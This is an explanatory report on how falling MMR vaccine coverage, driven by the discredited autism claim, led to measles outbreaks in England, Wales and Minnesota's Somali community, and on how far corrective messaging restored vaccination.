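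The same reasoning gives R = R0(1 − cE) for any coverage c. With one dose and 92% coverage, about the English level in the mid-1990s, R is 15 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.93), or 2.2. With 80% coverage it is 3.8. With 42%, the level coverage had fallen to among Somali two-year-olds in Minnesota by 2017, it is 9.1.

Lost immunity also leads to more cases while R is still below 1. A person who catches measles abroad and brings it home infects R others on average, they infect R² more, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − R) cases. That is 2 cases if R is 0.5, 5 if it is 0.8 and 20 if it is 0.95. A small drop in coverage may therefore go almost unnoticed in a well-protected population but cause a large outbreak in one that was already near the threshold.

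### Why there was no epidemic at 80%

England did not have an epidemic as soon as the virus arrived, although the simple formula predicted one at 80% coverage. The formula assumes that the whole population is as susceptible as two-year-olds, but toddlers also meet older children and adults, most of whom are immune.

In *The potential for measles transmission in England*, Choi, Gay and colleagues (2008) divided the population into five age groups and estimated how many people in each group a person with measles would infect. Using an R0 of 10.7, they estimated that a child under five would infect about 8.5 people if nobody were immune, 5.2 of them adults aged 25 or over. But most adults had caught measles in childhood, so Choi and colleagues assumed that 98% of those over 25 were immune, which cuts the 5.2 adult infections to 0.1.

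Schoolchildren were also better protected than toddlers. In November 1994 the health service offered a measles and rubella vaccine to everyone aged 5 to 16 and reached 92% of them. From 1996 it gave a second dose of MMR at about age four. Choi and colleagues estimated that in 2004–05, 27% of children aged two to four could catch measles, compared with 13% of those aged five to ten and 9% of those aged eleven to seventeen. They calculated that R was below 0.8 in 68 of England's 99 health districts.

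Averaging over all ages can make a country look safer than it is, however, because children spend much of their time with other children. Funk, Knapp and colleagues (2019), in *Combining serological and contact data to derive target immunity levels*, used blood surveys from 17 European countries and diaries in which people recorded whom they met. In Britain about 96% of people were immune, above the usual threshold. Adjusting for who met whom lowered the figure to 92%, just under the 93% cut-off that best predicted which countries would have large outbreaks in the following decade. The cut-off was right for only about 70% of the countries, so it is a rough guide.

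### Clusters of unvaccinated children

The distribution of unvaccinated children can matter more than their number. For example, ten schools of equal size might have pupils who mix only within their own school, with 98% of pupils immune in nine of the schools and 58% in the tenth. The average is 94%, just above the threshold for an R0 of 15. But R is 0.3 in the nine schools and 6.3 in the tenth, where one infected pupil could start an outbreak that reaches most of the pupils who are not immune.

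Real populations are somewhere between this example and perfect mixing. Parents who refuse a vaccine often know each other, belong to the same religious community or live in the same area, and their children go to the same nurseries. The Netherlands has some of the highest MMR coverage in Europe but has had repeated outbreaks of measles, mumps and rubella, according to *Social clustering of unvaccinated children in schools in the Netherlands*. Dutch parents can found and choose schools that match their convictions, which brings unvaccinated children together.

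*The role of vaccination coverage, individual behaviors, and the public health response* describes a computer simulation of measles in California. When clustering was lowest, 80% coverage was enough to prevent outbreaks, but preventing them at every level of clustering took about 95%. The simulated health officials traced the contacts of each case, which helps explain why 80% could be enough.

In England, Choi and colleagues found 14 districts where R was above 1, and 11 of them were in London. A national campaign that raised coverage by one or two percentage points everywhere would have done little to lower R in those districts.

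### The delay

Even in the worst year of the scare, the extra children who missed MMR were only about 0.1% of England's population, too few to change R much in a single year. But children who miss the vaccine stay susceptible until they catch measles or get vaccinated, and each year's births add more of them. Meanwhile, older children who had the vaccine in the 1994 campaign were leaving school. Choi and colleagues estimated that by 2004–05 about 1.1 million English children aged 2 to 17 could catch measles, some of them because a dose had failed.

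In *Measles Outbreaks in a Population with Declining Vaccine Uptake* (2003), Jansen, Stollenwerk and colleagues detected the change while outbreaks were still small. They estimated R from the average outbreak size, m, excluding isolated cases and using the formula R = 1 − 2/m. For England and Wales, their estimate rose from 0.47 in 1995–98 to 0.82 in 1999–2002, and the 90% confidence intervals (0.36–0.55 and 0.71–0.87) do not overlap. By their formula, the average outbreak had grown from about 4 cases to 11. They warned that measles could become endemic again, circulating continuously without new cases from abroad.

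R began to rise almost as soon as coverage fell in 1998, sooner than one would expect from refusals alone. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that earlier changes to the vaccination programme might have contributed. Their estimate is good evidence that Britain was moving towards the threshold, but weaker evidence that the autism claim explained all of the movement by 2002.

The table shows MMR coverage at age two alongside the number of confirmed measles cases in England and Wales. The coverage data are NHS figures collected by Deer in *News investigation nails a vaccine crisis*, and the case numbers are from the Vaccine Knowledge Project's *Measles*.

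| Year | Coverage at age two, year from April (%) | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 88.3 | 56 |
| 2003 | 79.9 | 438 |
| 2004 | 80.9 | 191 |
| 2005 | 84.1 | 77 |
| 2006 | 85.2 | 740 |
| 2007 | 84.6 | 990 |
| 2008 | 84.9 | 1,370 |
| 2009 | 88.2 | 1,144 |
| 2010 | 89.1 | 380 |
| 2011 | 91.2 | 1,087 |
| 2012 | – | 2,030 |

Vaccination coverage was lowest in 2003–04, and cases peaked nine years later. By then toddlers were about as well protected as before the scare, but the children who had missed the vaccine were at secondary school. Cases did not rise steadily in between, because an outbreak also needs someone to bring the virus in, which is largely a matter of luck. Cases fell sharply in 2004 and 2005, although Bedford and Elliman wrote in 2010 that they had risen every year since 1998. The 2005 total of 77 cases greatly understated the danger.

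Forecasts based on vaccination records, by contrast, were too high. Choi and colleagues thought that an outbreak of up to about 100,000 cases was possible by 2007–08, but laboratories confirmed fewer than 10,000 cases from 2006 to 2013. Catch-up vaccination and poor records were probably part of the reason. In a London audit, 24% of the five-year-olds listed as unvaccinated had received at least one dose. When Choi and colleagues assumed that half of the records listing children as unvaccinated were wrong, the possible outbreak shrank to about 6,000 cases. The official figures also left out single vaccines sold by private clinics.

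### The Swansea outbreak

The clearest British example of the delay is the area around Swansea, where the local newspaper had campaigned against MMR in 1997. The area had no confirmed measles cases for more than two years before November 2012. Then three people caught measles at a holiday camp in south-west England and separately brought it home, according to *Story of the Outbreak* (Hoffmann, 2013).

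Public Health Wales' *Measles surveillance and epidemiology* reports 447 laboratory-confirmed cases in Mid and West Wales by July 2013, with 64 of those patients admitted to hospital and one death. The person who died was a 25-year-old man. The official outbreak report, as summarised by Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, gives higher figures of 1,202 cases and 88 hospital admissions, which include cases that doctors reported without laboratory confirmation.

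Most of the 506 people in Wales with confirmed measles in 2013 were aged 10 to 24, with 164 aged 10 to 14 and 152 aged 15 to 24. The 10- to 14-year-olds had been due for their first dose between about 1999 and 2004, during the national scare. The Swansea toddlers whose coverage had dropped to 77% after the newspaper's campaign were now 16. Public Health Wales attributes the outbreak to low vaccination in the past, which it links to the media reports. The patients' ages fit this explanation well, but they don't distinguish the effect of the local campaign from that of the national scare.

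During the outbreak the Welsh health service gave more than 77,000 catch-up doses of MMR. For most of the previous fifteen years, a Swansea family that refused the vaccine would have seen little or no measles, and would have had no reason to think the decision had done any harm. Fine and colleagues point out that high coverage is hard to maintain when disease is rare for this reason. Parents compare a risk they have read about with a disease they never see because other people vaccinate.

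### Who catches measles

Some children catch measles in an outbreak because their parents decided not to vaccinate them, but outbreaks also reach infants who are too young for MMR. Once the antibodies from their mothers have faded, these infants depend on the immunity of the people around them. In 2012, 250 of the 1,920 people in England with confirmed measles were under one, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Measles* (2026). In the large English outbreak of 2023–24, Hani and colleagues found that infants made up 12% of cases and that 52% of those infants went into hospital, compared with 26% of children aged five to nine. Some of the infants probably stayed overnight only as a precaution.

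People with weakened immune systems often cannot safely have a live vaccine such as MMR, and measles is more dangerous to them. The UK Health Security Agency lists nine deaths from acute measles in England and Wales between 2006 and 2025. Five of those who died were children with an immune problem, including one in 2006 and one in 2008, and a sixth was an infant. Not all nine deaths can be blamed on the MMR scare, since the last came more than twenty years after it. The agency also lists the deaths of three children in 2009, 2019 and 2023 from subacute sclerosing panencephalitis, a brain disease that can appear years after a measles infection.

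Some vaccinated people also catch measles, because the vaccine did not work for them. In 2023–24 they made up about 7.5% of cases in England, and half of them had received both doses.

An outbreak can also spread beyond the community where it began. In *Epidemiologic Analysis of a Postelimination Measles Outbreak in Central Ohio, 2022–2023*, Martoma, Washam and colleagues (2024) traced 85 locally acquired cases in children. Before 20 November 2022, every patient was of Somali descent. On 7 November, two days before the city declared an outbreak, three infected children visited the same clinic in Columbus. Other families were there at the same time or within two hours after the children left, and the resulting infections began to appear on 20 November. The researchers linked 25 infections in all to that clinic. They associated spread in clinics with the appearance of measles outside the Somali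 community and later outside the city. Of the 90 children who had measles in Ohio that year, 25 were too young for the routine vaccine.

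## What happened in Minnesota between 2004 and 2017?

Minnesota has the largest Somali community in the United States, about 32,000 people in 2010. Refugees from Somalia's civil war began settling there in the early 1990s, many in and around Minneapolis. Somali toddlers were at first slightly better vaccinated than other Minnesotan children. Then their MMR coverage fell by 50 percentage points, about four times as much as in England, while coverage among other children in the state stayed level. Measles broke out in 2011, and a larger outbreak followed in 2017.

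### Coverage among children born from 2004 to 2014

The state health department measures MMR coverage at 24 months and groups children by year of birth, so its figures for 2004 and 2014 describe children who turned two in 2006 and 2016. Newspapers often treat these years as the years the children were two, which makes the fall in coverage look two years earlier than it was. Some reports also mix statewide figures with those for Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis and had lower coverage.

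The statewide figures below come from *Measles in Minnesota*, a presentation by the department's head of infectious disease (Ehresmann, 2019). The county figures come from *Childhood Vaccine Beliefs Reported by Somali and Non-Somali Parents* (Wolff and Madlon-Kay, 2014), Madlon-Kay and Smith (2017), and *Measles Outbreak*, a report on the second outbreak (Hall, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017).

| Area | Children | Somali descent, first dose (%) | Other children, first dose (%) |
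|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Born in 2004 | 92 | 88 |
| Minnesota | Born in 2014 | 42 | 89 |
| Hennepin County | Born in 2009 | 57 | 85 |
| Hennepin County | Aged 24 months in 2012 | 46 | 88 |
| Hennepin County | Born in 2014 | 35.6 | – |

A vaccine shortage or a general fault in the state's records would have lowered the figures in both columns, so the cause must have been specific to Somali families.

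The start of the fall is less clear. According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, two health department nurses who worked with Somali parents, Lynn Bahta and Asli Ashkir, told a national conference that the first decline was in 2005 and that coverage was 82% for 2007 and 63% for 2009. An Associated Press explainer carried by Medical Xpress (2017) gives 70% for 2008. These years are probably birth years too, since the figures fit between 92% and 42%. Hall and colleagues put the start later, with children born in 2008, who were due for MMR in 2009, after local television had publicised a fear that vaccines were causing autism. Children born in 2005 were due for it about two years before the broadcast.

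### Autism in the Minneapolis schools

CBS's television report *Autism Rates Soaring For Somalis In U.S* (2008), broadcast in July, said that a quarter of the 100 children in Minneapolis's early-childhood autism programme were Somali, although only about 6% of the district's pupils spoke or heard Somali at home. All the Somali children the schools had identified as autistic were born in the city. When the reporter asked one mother, Farah Osman, what had caused her son's autism, she said she believed it was vaccination.

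A month later the Star Tribune's *Autism statistics alarm Somalis* (2008) gave a lower figure of 14 out of 81 children, or 17%. Somali children made up a quarter of the class for the most severely autistic preschoolers. Judy Punyko, the state epidemiologist looking into the numbers, was already worried that Somali parents might stop vaccinating.

The health department then checked school records. Over the three school years to 2008, autism classes enrolled between 0.9% and 1.5% of Somali children aged three and four, but only 0.2% to 0.7% of other children that age, according to KHN's *Minnesota Study Confirms Local Somali Children More Likely Than Others*. The state's health commissioner, Sanne Magnan, said of the parents, "What they saw was real," as quoted in MPR News' *Higher rate of Somali kids in Mpls autism programs* (2009). But the department had counted children in autism classes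 rather than all children with autism, so Somali families might have heard more about the programme, or other families might have been using private services. The gap also narrowed over the three years.

A better count did not come until December 2013. In *Minneapolis Somali Autism Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Project*, Hewitt, Gulaid and colleagues (2013) at the University of Minnesota used health and school records to find children aged seven to nine who lived in Minneapolis in 2010 and met a standard definition of autism. They identified about 1 in 32 Somali children and, according to the journal version of the study, *Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD) Prevalence in Somali and Non-Somali Children*, 1 in 36 white children. Somali and white children were about equally likely to be identified, while Black and Hispanic children were less likely. The researchers also found that autistic Somali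 children were more likely than autistic children in any other group to have an intellectual disability. Hewitt told Vice that all the autistic Somali children had one, compared with about a third of the other autistic children.

The parents were therefore right that autism was common among their children and often severe, but as far as the records show, they were mistaken in thinking it was more common than among white children. Because the study relied on records, it may have missed children whom nobody had assessed, and it did not cover causes.

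Few Somali parents remembered any autistic children in Somalia, so they had a reason to suspect something about life in Minnesota. A Somali health worker told CBS that rural Somalia had no immunisation, but access to vaccines was not the only thing that changed when families moved to Minneapolis. Their children also met teachers and doctors trained to recognise autism, a condition for which the Somali language has no word. Teachers and doctors were identifying more autistic children across the state. The number of Minnesota children up to sixth grade in special education for autism rose from 648 in 1997 to 6,662 about a decade later, according to the Star Tribune. MMR was also a poor explanation for a difference in autism rates between Somali children and their classmates, because nearly equal shares of both groups had received it.

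### The campaign among Somali parents

Bahta said that Somali has no word for autism, and that parents who looked it up online found groups that blamed the MMR vaccine. She told The Washington Post, for a 2017 report reprinted in the Bangor Daily News, that activists from such groups also began coming to community health meetings and handing out pamphlets. Doctors started to hear parents refuse the vaccines due at twelve months.

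Wakefield first came to Minnesota in December 2010, seven months after the General Medical Council had struck him off. He spoke to about a hundred people at a Somali-owned restaurant (MPR News, *Controversial autism researcher tells local Somalis disease is solvable*, 2010). He told them that autism had a cause and could be solved, and that the authorities were "very scared" to look into it. He asked them to join a genetic study that he would raise the money for. Shukri Osman, whose twelve-year-old son was autistic, knew many people spoke badly of Wakefield, but said, "At least he's trying to give us answers and he's listening to us."

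He made at least three visits in 2010 and 2011. On 23 March 2011, when measles was already spreading in the city, he met privately with about 15 parents. Bahta recalled that an armed guard kept her, other health officials and reporters out of one meeting that year.

Patti Carroll, who organised the March meeting, said Wakefield did not plan to mislead anyone or tell parents not to vaccinate, according to MPR News' *Anti-vaccine doctor back in Mpls as health dept. fights measles outbreak* (2011). She added that some parents would rather their children caught measles and became immune that way. Wayne Rohde, a co-founder of the Vaccine Safety Council of Minnesota, said Somali parents had asked for the meeting. In MPR News' *Autism fears, measles spike among Minn. Somalis* (2011), he described Wakefield's message as "get vaccinated, but do your homework and know the risks."

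Even if that was all Wakefield told them, it was likely to put parents off. One of the "risks" was autism, and he had no good evidence that the vaccine caused it. Several parents had told Rohde that they were wary of MMR because measles is usually temporary and autism is permanent, which was a reasonable comparison given what they had heard.

Other Somalis opposed Wakefield from the start. Abdirahman Mohamed, a family doctor in Minneapolis, warned people to stay away and said Wakefield was offering "a fake hope" to mothers who wanted answers. Hodan Hassan, who had stopped vaccinating her four children after her daughter's autism diagnosis, went to the December talk and thought he was a hero. A friend who was a doctor then urged her to find out why other researchers had rejected his work. By March she was getting all four children up to date on their vaccines.

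### The outbreak of 2011

In February 2011 a 30-month-old Somali child came home from a trip to Kenya with measles. The outbreak that followed infected 21 people, 14 of whom were hospitalized. Eight of the 21 were of Somali descent, although some later articles describe the outbreak as mostly Somali. Sixteen of the patients were unvaccinated. Seven of these were too young for the vaccine, and the families of seven of the other nine had worried about its safety.

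At the time, 54% of Somali two-year-olds in Hennepin County had received MMR, according to Hall and colleagues. Health officials asked community leaders to help and held extra vaccination clinics, but few people came. Children's Hospital in Minneapolis prepared 600 doses for one weekend clinic. Twenty children and four adults turned up, and three of the 24 were Somali. The outbreak ended in April, but coverage kept falling.

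### The outbreak of 2017

Nobody knows how measles reached Minneapolis in 2017. The earliest known patient, a 19-month-old child, developed a rash on 30 March and had not travelled or met anyone known to be ill. Health officials learned of the outbreak only on 10 April, when a hospital reported a suspected case in another child from the same day-care centre. By the time laboratory tests confirmed measles, nine people were infectious and had already exposed another twenty who later fell ill, according to the Minnesota Department of Health (2018).

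The department's final count was 75 cases, the most in the state since 1990. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Health officials declare end of measles outbreak* (2017) had reported 79 cases in August 2017, but the department later revised the number. Sixty-one of the 75 patients were of Somali descent, and 68 were unvaccinated, including five who were too young for the vaccine. Half of the patients were two or younger. Twenty-one were hospitalized, for an average of five and a half days, and nobody died. In 1990, measles killed three of the 460 Minnesotans who caught it.

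Suaado Salah had followed her friends' advice not to give her children MMR. Her three-year-old son and 18-month-old daughter both caught measles. The girl spent four nights in hospital and needed oxygen. Salah had had measles as a child in Somalia, where a sister died of it at age three. She told The Washington Post she had thought her children would never get it in America.

Officials traced about 8,490 people exposed to the virus. Only about 700 of them, or 8%, were susceptible, which helps explain why the outbreak stopped at 75 cases even though MMR coverage among Somali toddlers was low.

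The health department also told exposed children who were not immune to stay away from school or day care for 21 days, the longest that measles normally takes to appear. Ehresmann describes different results at two day-care centres. One gave the department its list of children immediately, and officials sent home those who were not immune. Children the first patient had already infected fell ill, but measles spread no further inside the centre. The other centre took about two weeks to hand over its full list. Measles went through another round of infection there and spread to households, schools and the wider community.

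The delay mattered because a child who catches measles usually shows the first symptoms and becomes infectious 8 to 14 days later, so two weeks was long enough for newly infected children to infect others. With only two centres to compare, some of the difference may have been due to chance or to the number of unvaccinated children in each. Across the whole outbreak, 32 of the 75 patients caught measles in child care and 26 at home.

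The known costs came to $2.3 million, or about $31,000 per case. Children's Hospital spent $1.3 million of this, the state health department $600,000 and Hennepin County $400,000. The total leaves out pay that parents lost while staying home with excluded children.

Campaigners stayed active during the outbreak. On 30 April several groups held a meeting at a Somali-owned restaurant, where Mark Blaxill, a businessman with an autistic daughter, played down the danger of measles to about 90 people. Some of the audience booed the paediatricians who objected. *Anti-vax myth fuels fear behind Minnesota measles outbreak* (Zdechlik, 2017) reports that Somali community leaders were working closely with the health department to counter the autism claim.

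### Why parents believed the claim

The parents were not against vaccines in general. Wolff and Madlon-Kay surveyed 99 parents at a Minneapolis family clinic in 2012 and 2013, of whom 27 were Somali. Among the Somali parents, 22% had refused MMR for a child, compared with 6% of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in refusing any other vaccine, and 88% of the Somali parents agreed that every child should have all recommended vaccines. But 35% of the Somali parents believed that vaccines cause autism, compared with 8% of the others.

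Every Somali parent who believed that MMR caused autism said it was because they knew a child who had received the vaccine and then developed autism. In the mid-2000s about nine in ten Somali toddlers had the vaccine, so nearly every autistic child their parents knew would have had it first. The same coincidence had misled parents in Britain, and it was more persuasive in a close community where many people knew an autistic child.

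The survey was small, and only about half of the forms came back. People with strong views may have been more likely to fill them in. The confidence interval for Somali parents' odds of refusal runs from 1.2 to 18 times those of other parents. The health department's own interviews support the survey's findings. Every Somali parent interviewed about MMR said they had avoided it because of autism, according to The Hospitalist.

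Health officials could tell parents that MMR did not cause autism, but not what did. Idil Abdull, the mother of an autistic boy, told a radio reporter that parents wanted to hear what the health department would do to find out (Benson, 2011, *Somalis, Health Department at odds over autism, vaccines*). The new health commissioner, Ed Ehlinger, replied that his staff lacked the skills to research the causes of autism and that this was work for universities and federal agencies. This was probably true, but it left Wakefield as the doctor offering to look. Abdull went to the federal agencies herself and obtained more than $400,000 for the study that Hewitt and colleagues later carried out.

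Information in the community spreads mostly by word of mouth. Ashkir, who is Somali herself, said that Somalis share information freely, give each other unsolicited advice and persuade one another easily. When her department trained six mothers in child development, autism and the diseases that vaccines prevent, the information reached 82 of their relatives, friends and neighbours within three months. The autism claim could spread the same way, and the department's leaflets and videos had little effect on it.

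Many parents meant to vaccinate later. *In measles outbreak, a misconception about vaccines still plagues Somali community* (Star Tribune, 2017) describes Fahmo Sayid, a mother of three who planned to wait until her oldest child was seven and the younger two were four, because she had heard that early vaccination could harm a child's speech. Minnesota requires MMR for child care and school but lets parents opt out on grounds of conscience, so her children could attend day care without it. The unvaccinated share at 24 months includes children like hers, so it overstates how many would never get the vaccine. This made little difference to the outbreak, since most of the patients were toddlers.

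### Wakefield's part in the fall

In 2017 Wakefield told The Washington Post, "I don't feel responsible at all," and said that the Somalis had already been concerned and that he was responding to them. The dates partly support him. Almost all the children born in 2008 had turned two before his first visit, and their coverage was about 70%, so 22 points of the 50-point drop had already happened. In Hennepin County, coverage had dropped from over 90% to 54% by the time of the 2011 outbreak. *Measles outbreak in Somali American community follows anti-vaccine talks* (Dyer, 2017) describes uptake as "falling quickly" when Wakefield held his meetings.

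Some parents had turned against the vaccine before the television report. Hodan Hassan stopped vaccinating when her daughter was diagnosed at about the age of one. The girl was six in 2011, so this was in about 2006. Another mother, Kaltun, told Benson in 2011 that her younger son had stopped talking after his MMR injection and that she had therefore not immunised her six-year-old daughter, who had also been due for the vaccine in about 2006. Two families are weak evidence, but their dates fit Bahta's account of a decline that began with children born in 2005.

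Wakefield's claim very probably started the fall in coverage, although his visits did not. The worry about autism was local, but the idea that MMR was to blame came largely from his 1998 paper and the groups that had repeated it since. His talks may have contributed to the further 28-point fall among children born after 2008, but so may the pamphlets, advice from friends, and inaccurate stories that the 2013 study had found an unusually high rate of autism among Somali children. These all reached the same families in the same years, and nobody has been able to separate their effects.

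### Somali families in Norway

Coverage also fell among Somali families in Norway. *Measles vaccine coverage among children born to Somali immigrants in Norway* (Jenness, Aavitsland and colleagues, 2021) linked the national population and immunisation registers for 11,334 children born in Norway from 2000 to 2016 whose parents both came from Somalia. Of those born in 2016, 85% had a measles vaccine by the end of the year they turned two, compared with 96% of all Norwegian children. The Somali children's coverage for whooping cough was about average, so their parents were using the health service and accepting other vaccines.

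Coverage fell by 0.7 percentage points a year for boys and 0.2 for girls. Among children born in 2016, coverage was 5.9 points lower for boys than for girls. Distance from a clinic or difficulty with Norwegian should affect sons and daughters equally. But autism is diagnosed more often in boys, and a Somali mother in an earlier British study had described MMR as a problem only for boys. The gap is good indirect evidence that fear of autism was keeping some parents away from the vaccine.

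MMR coverage was 6.7 percentage points lower among children whose mothers had lived in Norway for at least six years than among those whose mothers had arrived within the previous two. This counts against the idea that families refused the vaccine because they were new to the country and did not understand its health service. Families who had lived there longer may have had more time to hear the claim that MMR causes autism.

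The registers record injections and dates, but not why a parent refused or what that parent had heard. They also cannot distinguish refusal from delay, and they miss unreported doses given abroad. Evidence about motives has to come from conversations. After a 2011 measles outbreak in Oslo, which began with a case from Ethiopia and spread mainly among unvaccinated Somali children, community members told health officials that many parents believed MMR caused autism.

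In two Stockholm districts where about 30% of residents are of Somali origin, MMR coverage was about 70% in 2012 and had been low since the late 1990s, according to The Communication Initiative. These coverage figures include all children in the districts, not only Somali ones, but they suggest that the autism claim was keeping coverage down in parts of Sweden while Somali toddlers in Minnesota were still well protected.

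Jenness and colleagues think that the Norwegian and Minnesotan declines happened at about the same time because Somali families in different countries share news and advice. This is plausible for the early years, but coverage in Norway then levelled off for about the last eight birth years of the study, roughly 2009 to 2016, while in Minnesota it kept falling, from about 70% among children born in 2008 to 42% among those born in 2014. Contact between families could have spread the claim to both places, but it does not explain why so many more parents acted on it in Minnesota. The local campaign and the publicity about autism in Minneapolis schools are likely reasons, though the two countries also differ in their health services and in how they offer vaccines.

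## Did vaccination recover once the claim was refuted?

Vaccination in England recovered slowly. MMR coverage at age two rose from its low of 79.9% in 2003–04 to 91.2% in 2011–12, and peaked at 92.7% in 2013–14, according to NHS figures. Most of the rise came before the official verdicts on Wakefield. When the Lancet retracted his paper in February 2010, coverage was about 88%, and England had already regained about three-quarters of the coverage it had lost since 1997–98.

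Researchers published the first Danish cohort study in November 2002, the heaviest press coverage ended that year, and Deer reported Wakefield's legal funding in February 2004. Vaccination rates began to rise at about the same time, and nobody has separated the effects of these events. The recovery doesn't show that many parents changed their minds, because each year's figure describes a new group of parents. Parents of one-year-olds in 2008, for example, were deciding years after the worst headlines.

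MMR coverage fell again after 2013–14, to 88.9% in 2023–24. During the scare, coverage had fallen almost only for MMR, but this time it fell by about as much for the other routine vaccines for small children. A problem affecting all of these vaccines, such as trouble getting appointments, is a more likely cause than a return of the autism claim.

### Minnesota after the 2017 outbreak

MMR vaccination in Minnesota rose within weeks of the start of the 2017 outbreak, from about 2,700 doses a week beforehand to 9,964 a week at the height of the response, according to Hall and colleagues. Not all of these doses went to children whose parents had been refusing the vaccine, because the health department had also advised early second doses for many children who had already had one.

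Somali staff at the department later telephoned 300 Somali families who had put off MMR for 380 children and then accepted it during the outbreak. Most had accepted it because they were afraid of measles, Ehresmann reports, and most thought it had been a good decision. A few parents worried that their child's speech or behaviour had changed after the injection. When staff followed up with the families they could reach, the problem had either gone away or had existed before the injection. The survey left out families who still refused. Some parents may also have given polite answers, because the callers worked for the department that had been urging people to vaccinate.

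Fear of measles can outweigh fear of autism without removing it. *The Case for Assessing the Drivers of Measles Vaccine Uptake* (Kaufman, Rak et al., 2024), a review, cites a survey in which over 70% of Somali parents in Minnesota named autism as their main concern about the vaccine. Once the outbreak ended, these parents had less reason to vaccinate their children promptly.

Vaccination coverage among Somali toddlers rose from 42% to about 58% in the year after the outbreak, according to MPR News' *A year after severe outbreak, more Somali-American kids are vaccinated against measles* (2018). By 2021, coverage among Somali two-year-olds had fallen to about 35%, below the original 42%, according to Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news outlet. An Associated Press story from February 2026, reprinted as Daily Pioneer's *Fear among Somali community compounds public health woe*, put the figure at about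 24%. By then, Minnesota had had four measles outbreaks since 2011.

Worry about autism itself had also grown. The same story reports an estimated autism rate among Somali four-year-olds in Minnesota 3.5 times that of white four-year-olds. That gap is much wider than the one Hewitt and colleagues found among older children in Minneapolis in 2010. Researchers could not explain the gap, so officials still had no answer for parents who asked about the cause.

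### Ohio after its outbreak

In Ohio, an outbreak did not produce even a temporary rise in first doses given on time. Martoma, Martoma and Majumder (2025), in *Measles Vaccination Coverage After a Postelimination Outbreak*, used the medical records of a large group of children's clinics around Columbus, whose patients included 84 of the 90 children who caught measles in the state in 2022. They counted a first dose as on time if the child had it between 12 and 16 months. The share of children vaccinated on time was 53.6% when the outbreak began, 53.8% a year later and 53.6% after 20 months. These figures are not comparable with Minnesota's, which count first doses given up to the second birthday.

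| Measure | Children | Start of outbreak (%) | After 12 months (%) | After 20 months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dose on time | Somali descent | 35.7 | 34.8 | 33.5 |
| First dose on time | Other | 55.4 | 55.7 | 55.6 |
| At least one dose by age seven | Somali descent | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| At least one dose by age seven | Other | 77.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

The rate of timely vaccination changes slowly because it covers every patient from 16 months up to 15 years old, and a child who missed the window before the outbreak permanently counts as late. Only about one in eight of these children would have reached 16 months during the 20-month study. If timely vaccination among them had risen by ten percentage points, the overall rate would have risen by little more than one. The confidence interval for the actual change has an upper limit of 0.4 points, so the rise among new toddlers was probably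 no more than about three points, assuming the rest of the patients stayed much the same. Similarly, the small decline for Somali children could reflect a much larger one among the youngest.

Somali children had caught up with the others by age seven. Martoma and colleagues suggest that school-entry rules and check-ups before kindergarten may explain this, which would mean that many Somali parents were delaying the vaccine rather than refusing it for good. But those seven-year-olds were born several years before today's toddlers, who may not catch up in the same way. Delay is also dangerous because measles spread through Minnesota's day-care centres, which children attend before they start school.

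### What happens when people hear a correction

The best-known trial of correcting the claim is *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), in which Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to read one of four messages or an unrelated text. One message explained that there was no evidence that MMR causes autism. The others described the diseases MMR prevents, showed pictures of sick children, or told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles.

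None of the four messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The correction did persuade people that the vaccine does not cause autism. But among the parents who were most hostile to vaccines at the start, 45% of those who read the correction were likely to give MMR to another child, compared with 70% of those who read the unrelated text. One explanation is that being told they were wrong about autism reminded these parents of their other objections to the vaccine.

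Later experiments have been more encouraging. Horne, Powell and colleagues (2015), in *Countering antivaccination attitudes*, found that material on the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella improved people's attitudes to vaccines, while a correction of the autism claim did no better or worse than an unrelated text. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) told people that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, and this weakened belief in a link with autism. Schmid and Betsch (2019) had people listen to or read a debate in which someone argued against vaccination. The argument did less damage when an advocate for science answered it, either with facts or by pointing out the misleading technique, but it still did some. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that corrections rarely make false beliefs stronger.

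Corrections therefore usually make people's beliefs more accurate, at least for a while, but it is much less certain that they change behavior. Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after a single message, so they did not test what happens when a parent hears the claim again from a cousin the next week.

Minnesota's officials reached a similar view from experience. They told MPR News that focusing on debunking the autism link had not been very effective, and that they had learned to talk about child development in general before bringing up vaccines. The department hired more Somali outreach workers and arranged for imams and clinicians to speak together, sometimes during Ramadan. According to Sahan Journal, Munira Maalimisaq, a Somali nurse practitioner in Minneapolis, tells parents that a vaccine is like teaching the body to read, so that it can recognise the virus.

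Some research supports this approach. Kaufman and colleagues cite a pooled analysis, which found that a recommendation from a health worker and vaccination on the spot were the most effective ways to raise uptake. Polling by KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, found that adults with a doctor or nurse they trusted were less likely to believe false claims about vaccines, even after adjusting for education, political party and insurance. But people who already distrust medicine are less likely to have a doctor or nurse they trust, so the poll can't show that having one protects people against false claims.

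The approach takes a lot of staff time, and Ehresmann called one-to-one relationships important but "not scalable". Her 2019 presentation included a Somali proverb: "When a lie gets out the truth cannot catch it." Coverage later fell to 24%, so the outreach did not produce a lasting recovery. It may still have helped, because nobody knows how low coverage would have gone without it.

### Two scares over the HPV vaccine

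Officials in Minnesota and England disputed the autism claim throughout. Scares about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, show more clearly what happens when a government appears to accept a doubt about a vaccine. Denmark and Japan both had such a scare in the 2010s, and their governments responded differently.

Danish newspapers and television reported on girls who had developed dizziness, fainting and long-lasting pain after HPV vaccination, and a television documentary in March 2015 made the reports widely known. Uptake fell from about 90% to below 40% in the worst-affected age groups, although the Danish Health Authority kept recommending the vaccine. The government opened clinics for girls with symptoms and asked for a European review, which found no evidence that the vaccine had caused them. In May 2017 the authority began a campaign with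 the Danish Cancer Society and the Danish Medical Association, using Facebook and the stories of women who had had cervical cancer. About twice as many girls started the course that year as in 2016, and uptake later returned to near its former level. The campaign may not have caused all of this recovery, because press coverage was also changing and there was no comparison group.

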